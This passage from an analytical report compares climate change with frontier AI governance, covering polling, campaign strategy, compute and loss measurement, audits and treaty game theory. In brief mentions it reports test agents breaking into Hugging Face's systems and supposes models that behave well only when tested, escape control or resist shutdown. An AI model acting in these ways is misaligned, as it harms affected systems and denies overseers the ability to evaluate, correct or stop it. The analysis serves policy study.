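| More concerned than excited about AI, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | Pew Research Center |
| Government should formally review new models, June 2026 | 76% | 64% | Star-Telegram |
| The risks are very serious, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| Want more regulation, October 2026 | 74% | 61% | Navigator Research |

The 22-point gap on AI's speed is about as wide as the gap on the cause of warming was in 2001. The questions are too different for the climate gap to predict how opinion on AI will change, but party leaders are now sending the kind of cues that divided people over climate. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage. *Democrats see AI hate as winning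 issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes Democrats turning anxiety about AI into a campaign theme. Neither party has yet established itself as the more trusted on AI, and 39% of adults in Labow's poll trust neither to handle it well.

Americans agree more about the danger of AI than about the remedy. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down if it meant falling behind other countries. Trump's voters cared most about keeping the lead. *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (Fox News, 2026) reports the most worrying figures for supporters of a treaty. Six in ten Democrats want the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans want it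 to act alone. If Campbell and Kay are right, campaigners who present a treaty as the only answer may lead some Republicans to doubt the danger.

### What can AI campaigners say?

People warning about AI can't copy climate science's 97% message, because AI researchers don't agree about catastrophe. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in a study published in 2024, and the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. Between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or more, depending on the question's wording. Campaigners could honestly claim a narrower consensus, since 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority.

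Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, as some worry. In three experiments with 10,800 people, headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about harms such as bias and disinformation, which worried people more to begin with. The experiments measured concern, which the climate studies suggest is easier to raise than public support.

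*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, advises AI safety advocates to lead with everyday matters, because climate advocates relied too long on graphs and fear. It cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people worried about job losses and 27% about AI escaping control. The essay's advice may already need updating, since 44% of respondents in Navigator Research's October poll put safety and security among their top two concerns, compared with 35% for the economy. However, the safety answer covered scams and cyberattacks as well as threats to humanity. Another essay, *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, advises campaigners to sound hopeful and suggest constructive things people can do now. More evidence supports this advice, as a hopeful message worked most consistently in the test by Goldwert and colleagues.

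### AI's own protesters

PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, holds legal demonstrations and lobbies politicians. In August 2025 it published a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul safety commitments. Stop AI, a smaller American group, has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested some of its members. No before-and-after survey like the one on the M25 blockade seems to exist for either group, so their effect on opinion is unknown.

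The climate results may not carry over to AI. Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for fifty years when Just Stop Oil appeared, so people could tell the two apart. Few people could name a moderate AI safety group. If people first hear of the movement through a road blockade or something worse, they will have no moderate group to compare it with.

The largest opposition to AI is local opposition to data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% of Americans oppose new data centres in their area and 21% support them.

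### Should campaigners link AI to climate change?

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* also recommends one broad movement against every kind of AI harm, just as climate campaigners treat heatwaves and rising seas as one problem. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, argues that both problems now lack political will more than technical solutions. People who already take warming seriously can grasp the comparison quickly, and data centres are a concern in both debates. Gallup found that 46% of Americans worry a great deal about data centres' environmental impact, slightly more than worry about warming, according to UPI (2026). PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that such concern has grown over the past year.

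The argument against comparing AI to climate change is that it could bring the partisan divide over climate into the AI debate. In Labow's poll, similar shares of Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers, but they diverged on limiting environmental harm. Republicans may stop listening to warnings that present AI as the next global warming.

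The second argument seems stronger for American audiences. The comparison is safer in countries where climate is less partisan, or among officials who want to know how a treaty works. An alliance with opponents of data centres could cross party lines if it focuses on electricity bills and land. But many of these opponents would be satisfied if the company built somewhere else, even though the model it trained there would be just as dangerous.

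## How does AI differ from climate change in speed, measurability and number of actors?

Climate institutions suit a problem that changes slowly, that outsiders can measure in tonnes, and that nearly every country helps to cause. AI changes quickly, has no comparable unit of measurement, and is developed mainly in a few countries, though that concentration helps governance less than people often assume.

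### Years for climate, months for AI

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI published on 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022, or roughly one model every four months. At this pace, OpenAI trains several models between the UN AI Panel's yearly reports, and many more over the longer cycles of the climate processes.

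| Process | Length | New OpenAI models in that time |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC assessment cycle | 6–7 years | about 20 |
| Paris pledges and global stocktake | 5 years | about 15 |
| Paris emissions reports | 2 years | about 6 |
| UN AI Panel's main report | 1 year | about 3 |

AI progress has also accelerated. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of test results grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before. Release dates understate how far AI has advanced, because companies use new models internally before they sell them. In July, agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face's systems.

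Most climate damage builds up gradually and visibly, with tipping points the main exception. The sea rises by a few millimetres a year, and each flood adds to records that insurers and weather services have kept for decades. Some harm from AI would also be gradual, such as job losses, which would show up in employment statistics. But an engineered pandemic, or an agent that escapes its developers' control, could do most of its damage at once, and a model that recognizes tests and behaves well in them might give little warning. Governments limited emissions only after warming had become visible, and if they wait for equally clear evidence of harm from AI, it might not come until a disaster happens.

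AI is easier to reverse than climate change in one respect. A coal plant can run for forty years and much of its CO2 stays in the air for centuries, but a company can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes. Switching it off is enough only while nobody else has a copy and the model doesn't resist shutdown.

### How a country counts its emissions

Climate officials call their system MRV, for measurement, reporting and verification. Very few chimneys have a meter, so a government compiles most of its inventory by multiplication:

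emissions = activity × emission factor

Activity is a quantity such as tonnes of coal burned, which governments know from customs, tax and energy records. The emission factor is how much gas each unit produces. With the IPCC's default values, a tonne of ordinary hard coal produces about 2.44 tonnes of CO2, so a country that burns 10 million tonnes of it emits about 24.4 million tonnes. The method works well because a fuel's carbon content largely determines how much CO2 it produces. A more efficient furnace gets more heat from each tonne of coal but releases about the same amount of CO2, unless someone captures it.

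Emissions of other greenhouse gases are harder to measure than those of CO2. The IPCC's 2006 guidelines assume that a dairy cow belches 128 kilograms of methane a year in North America and 58 in India, but the amount varies with breed and feed. A gas well may leak almost nothing or a great deal, depending on whether someone left a hatch open. Researchers usually put the uncertainty in world emissions at about 8% for fossil CO2 and 30% for methane.

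Under the Paris Agreement, countries must submit a transparency report every two years. It contains the country's greenhouse gas inventory, compiled with the IPCC's methods, and the indicators the country has chosen to track its own pledge. Rich countries must also report the finance they have provided. Outside experts review the report, and other governments can question the country. The experts may point out errors and gaps but may not judge whether the pledge is ambitious enough. Developing countries that lack capacity can cover fewer gases and years, and the poorest countries and small islands may report when they can. Fewer than half of the members met the first deadline, at the end of 2024.

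### Checking the count from the air

Scientists can detect errors in a country's greenhouse gas inventory because the gases drift beyond its borders. They measure concentrations at stations, from aircraft and from satellites, then use wind models to trace the gases back to their source. This method revealed a serious breach of the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, which every country had agreed to stop producing, had risen by about 25% since 2012. A second team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half or more of the rise to eastern China. China then cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell.

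Ramón Alvarez and colleagues (2018) combined ground and aircraft measurements at American oil and gas sites and found that the industry had leaked about 60% more methane in 2015 than the official inventory showed. The inventory multiplied the number of valves, tanks and other equipment by typical leak rates, which missed the few sites where something had gone badly wrong. Satellites can now find large leaks like these within days. CO2 is harder to check from space because a power station's plume adds very little to the large amount already in the air.

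Detecting a methane leak does not ensure that anyone fixes it. UNEP runs a service that alerts governments and companies to large methane plumes, but only about 1% of its alerts had drawn a substantive reply by late 2024. The share reached 12% a year later. Monitoring equipment can also fail. MethaneSAT, a satellite that an American environmental charity launched in March 2024, stopped responding after 15 months.

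### Counting a training run

Anyone who knows a few facts about a training run can estimate its compute with a similar multiplication:

operations = chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and the developer gets 40% of that speed in practice. The run takes about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is three times the EU AI Act's threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, but less than a third of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in California's SB 53.

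The count itself can be about as good as a coal inventory. The trouble is that compute has no stable equivalent of the emission factor, because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured this by combining 38 sets of tests into one scale and fitting a simple relationship:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

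Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's models, each trained with a single recipe, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six. Under a fixed cap, developers would have 6 × 6 = 36 times as much effective compute after two years. A legal training run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would then match one that takes about 10<sup>27</sup> today.

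The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three families ranged from no gain to fiftyfold a year, and fiftyfold would compound to 2,500 after two years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold, which compounds to nine over the same period. There may be no single correct number. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help little in small runs and a lot in large ones. The IPCC's estimate of warming per tonne of CO2 is also uncertain, but its likely range spans a factor of a little over two, and engineering advances don't raise the warming per tonne every year.

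A disclosure by Anthropic on 4 December 2026 suggests that training compute is an unreliable guide to AI capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that set new records. Those models would fall below SB 53's threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, adds that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> since June. At a sixfold yearly gain, that tenfold reduction would offset only about 15 months of progress.

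Limiting compute is still a useful way to limit research, because developers need compute to try out ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of progress as proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>. In this model, halving a company's research compute would slow its progress by about 27%, whatever the size of its largest run. The exponents are guesses, but the model gives a reason to limit a company's total research compute instead of any single run.

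### Who can check the count?

A training run releases no gas that other countries can measure. Satellite images of a data centre's cooling equipment give a rough idea of its power use, but they do not show whether the chips are training a model or running one for customers. Outsiders therefore depend on the company's own records.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose something close to a national emissions inventory. Each company would log every job its chips run, with the chip-hours and the purpose, and publish the totals after an independent audit. They admit that their basic method would fail if companies had a strong reason to cheat, but argue that extra checks could hold the error to about 6%. That would be slightly better than the usual uncertainty for fossil CO2, but it is untested. An auditor would also have to judge which jobs count as research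 into greater capabilities, which can't be calculated from chemistry the way CO2 from burning fuel can. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping such research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year.

Voluntary disclosure has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The Paris Agreement can require open reports because a country gives away little by publishing how much coal it burned, but AI companies' records contain trade secrets, so a public version will always leave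 something out.

### Measuring the model instead

If compute is a poor guide, regulators could measure loss, which is closer to ability. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-two chance would have a loss of 0.69. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for comparing developers on this measure. Pachocki also proposed "common limits", based partly on loss, that companies would not cross until they could monitor their models better, and expects the next transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data.

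Better algorithms can't get around a limit on loss as they can a compute cap, at least in the first stage of training. But companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which makes its loss per token look lower. Scoring loss per character on a shared set of test texts would mostly fix that. Cheating is a harder problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would appear to comply because giving every Z a probability of zero makes its loss infinite. They still support the limit if auditors are competent, but warn that companies would accumulate discoveries they couldn't use, allowing a sudden jump if one stopped complying.

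The most serious objection is that loss ignores the later training that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an agent. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. Conversely, OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before, but Radar Digital reports that measured abilities have not sped up to match. A cap on loss alone could push developers to do more of this later training, which Kaplan thinks could make models less safe.

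Capability tests examine the finished model and, unlike measures of compute or loss, link it to potential harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the steps of a biological attack with and without a model's help. If 10% succeeded without the model and 40% with it, the model would have raised the success rate by 30 percentage points. Such results measure what the model helps people do, which is much closer to what a regulator wants to know.

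Capability tests also have limits. A failed test may mean only that the testers prompted the model badly, and a company can run the full set only after it has built the model, whereas it can calculate compute in advance. Test results also can't be added up on a common scale. Lewis (2026) observes in *General capability* that one more degree Celsius is always the same amount of heat, while one more point on an AI test might mean a small improvement or a large one. Sudden progress is also hard to detect reliably. Using simulated data, Ho, Denain and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two or three months, but their method also reported a speed-up in 38% of the cases that had none. Compute is therefore probably best for deciding which developers to examine, and tests are probably best for deciding what those developers may do.

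### A few builders and many copies

China, the United States, India and the European Union emitted about 59% of the world's fossil CO2 in 2023. AI is far more concentrated. The United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, and three American companies offer the strongest public models. Nvidia designs most of the chips these companies use, TSMC manufactures the chips on ASML's machines, and three companies make nearly all of the fast memory the chips need.

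Having fewer actors does not necessarily make AI easier to control than climate change. A treaty with two essential members is simpler to negotiate than one with 195, and inspectors can visit a few hundred large data centres. But fossil fuel production is also concentrated. The research group InfluenceMap linked 80% of fossil and cement CO2 from 2016 to 2022 to 57 companies and state producers. These producers are still hard to govern because many belong to governments that defend them at every COP. The US and Chinese governments have at least as much reason to protect their leading AI companies.

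The leading AI developers are also close together. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier rose by 0.55 a year, so four or five months of progress separated them. None of these developers can slow down for long without falling behind the others.

Open weights weaken control further. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can copy and run the model, and can train away its refusals. No government can then recall it. The best open models trail the frontier by some months, so a handful of companies control the newest capabilities only for a while. Training also needs fewer chips over time. If the sixfold estimate is right, the example run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,700 in a year and 280 in two. A run that small could fit in a rented room,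 where inspectors would have much more trouble finding it than they would a building with 10,000 chips.

Anthropic's disclosure alarmed some supporters of compute-based treaties for this reason. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) asked whether unmonitored clusters might already be large enough to be dangerous, which would undermine Plan A. A reply pointed out that Anthropic was describing most of its models, not necessarily its strongest, and that the answer depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. Nobody outside the companies knows that figure. Concentration therefore makes it feasible to control the newest models, but governments would have to use the time before everyone else has them to prepare.

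### Which problem is harder?

*Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Governance Problems* (Ojanen, 2025) compares climate change and AI on eight attributes that affect how governments can handle them. Below is a rough comparison on those attributes, based on the evidence as of late 2026.

| Attribute | Climate change | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific certainty | Cause settled, size of warming fairly well known | Experts disagree about the chance of catastrophe |
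| Where harm falls | Often far from the main emitters | Wherever someone can run or reach a model |
| When harm falls | Over decades and centuries | Possibly within months or years |
| Linearity | Nearly linear, apart from tipping points | Unknown |
| Path dependence | Power stations and cities last for decades | Published weights are permanent |
| Accountability | Emitters' shares are known, but harm is hard to trace | Few developers, but their logs are private |
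| Capacity to address it | Clean substitutes exist for most uses | No reliable way yet to align much more capable models |
| Cost of acting | Replacing the energy system | Giving up or delaying AI's benefits |

Ojanen concludes that climate change may be the harder long-term problem because it involves a clearer conflict between generations. Those who build dangerous AI may well suffer the consequences themselves, which should give them a stronger reason for caution. But both problems could have irreversible outcomes, through a climate tipping point or an advanced AI system that pursues the wrong aims, and Ojanen recommends precaution in both.

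The essay *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing what a country gains from not cooperating. It ranks one player's outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| What happens | Climate, short term | Climate, long term | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Only the other side cooperates | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Neither cooperates | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only this side cooperates | 1 | 1 | 1 |

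In the short term, climate change is an ordinary free-rider problem. Later, on this account, the damage becomes so severe that a stable climate is worth more than any gain from free-riding, and a country will cut emissions if it trusts others to do the same. With AI, the temptation to race ahead never fades, because a lead doesn't use up a resource and may compound, rivals can't see each other's progress well, and the race might have only one decisive round. The temptation exists even if the prize isn't real, as long as leaders believe in it. Cooperation could also get harder with time, because a six-month lead is worth more when AI improves faster.

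The essay is too hopeful about climate change. Barrett's model implies that coalitions can stay small even when cooperation would bring large gains, and three decades of UN climate conferences fit that better than a gradual change in attitudes. Where emissions have fallen, cheap solar panels probably did more than fear of climate disaster. Climate change therefore doesn't prove that such cooperation problems solve themselves, and AI may be less exceptional than the essay suggests.

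The AI half also has weak points, some of which the essay concedes. A country that races may lose control of what it builds, which would put "only the other side cooperates" closer to 1 than 4. If both governments came to believe this, each would prefer that both hold back. Evidence like the Hugging Face break-in might move them toward that belief. The race has also had several rounds so far. Developers release models every few months and copy one another quickly, so rivals have repeated chances to respond and a permanent lead is less likely.

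Nuclear weapons are another possible counterexample, since rival powers agreed to limit them despite a strong temptation to get ahead. According to the essay, those agreements relied on conditions AI lacks. Each side could retaliate after an attack, monitors could detect most test explosions, and diplomats had decades to build trust. Better monitoring of compute could supply part of what is missing. As in the two-player game, a government gains less from racing in secret if its rival will notice within weeks.
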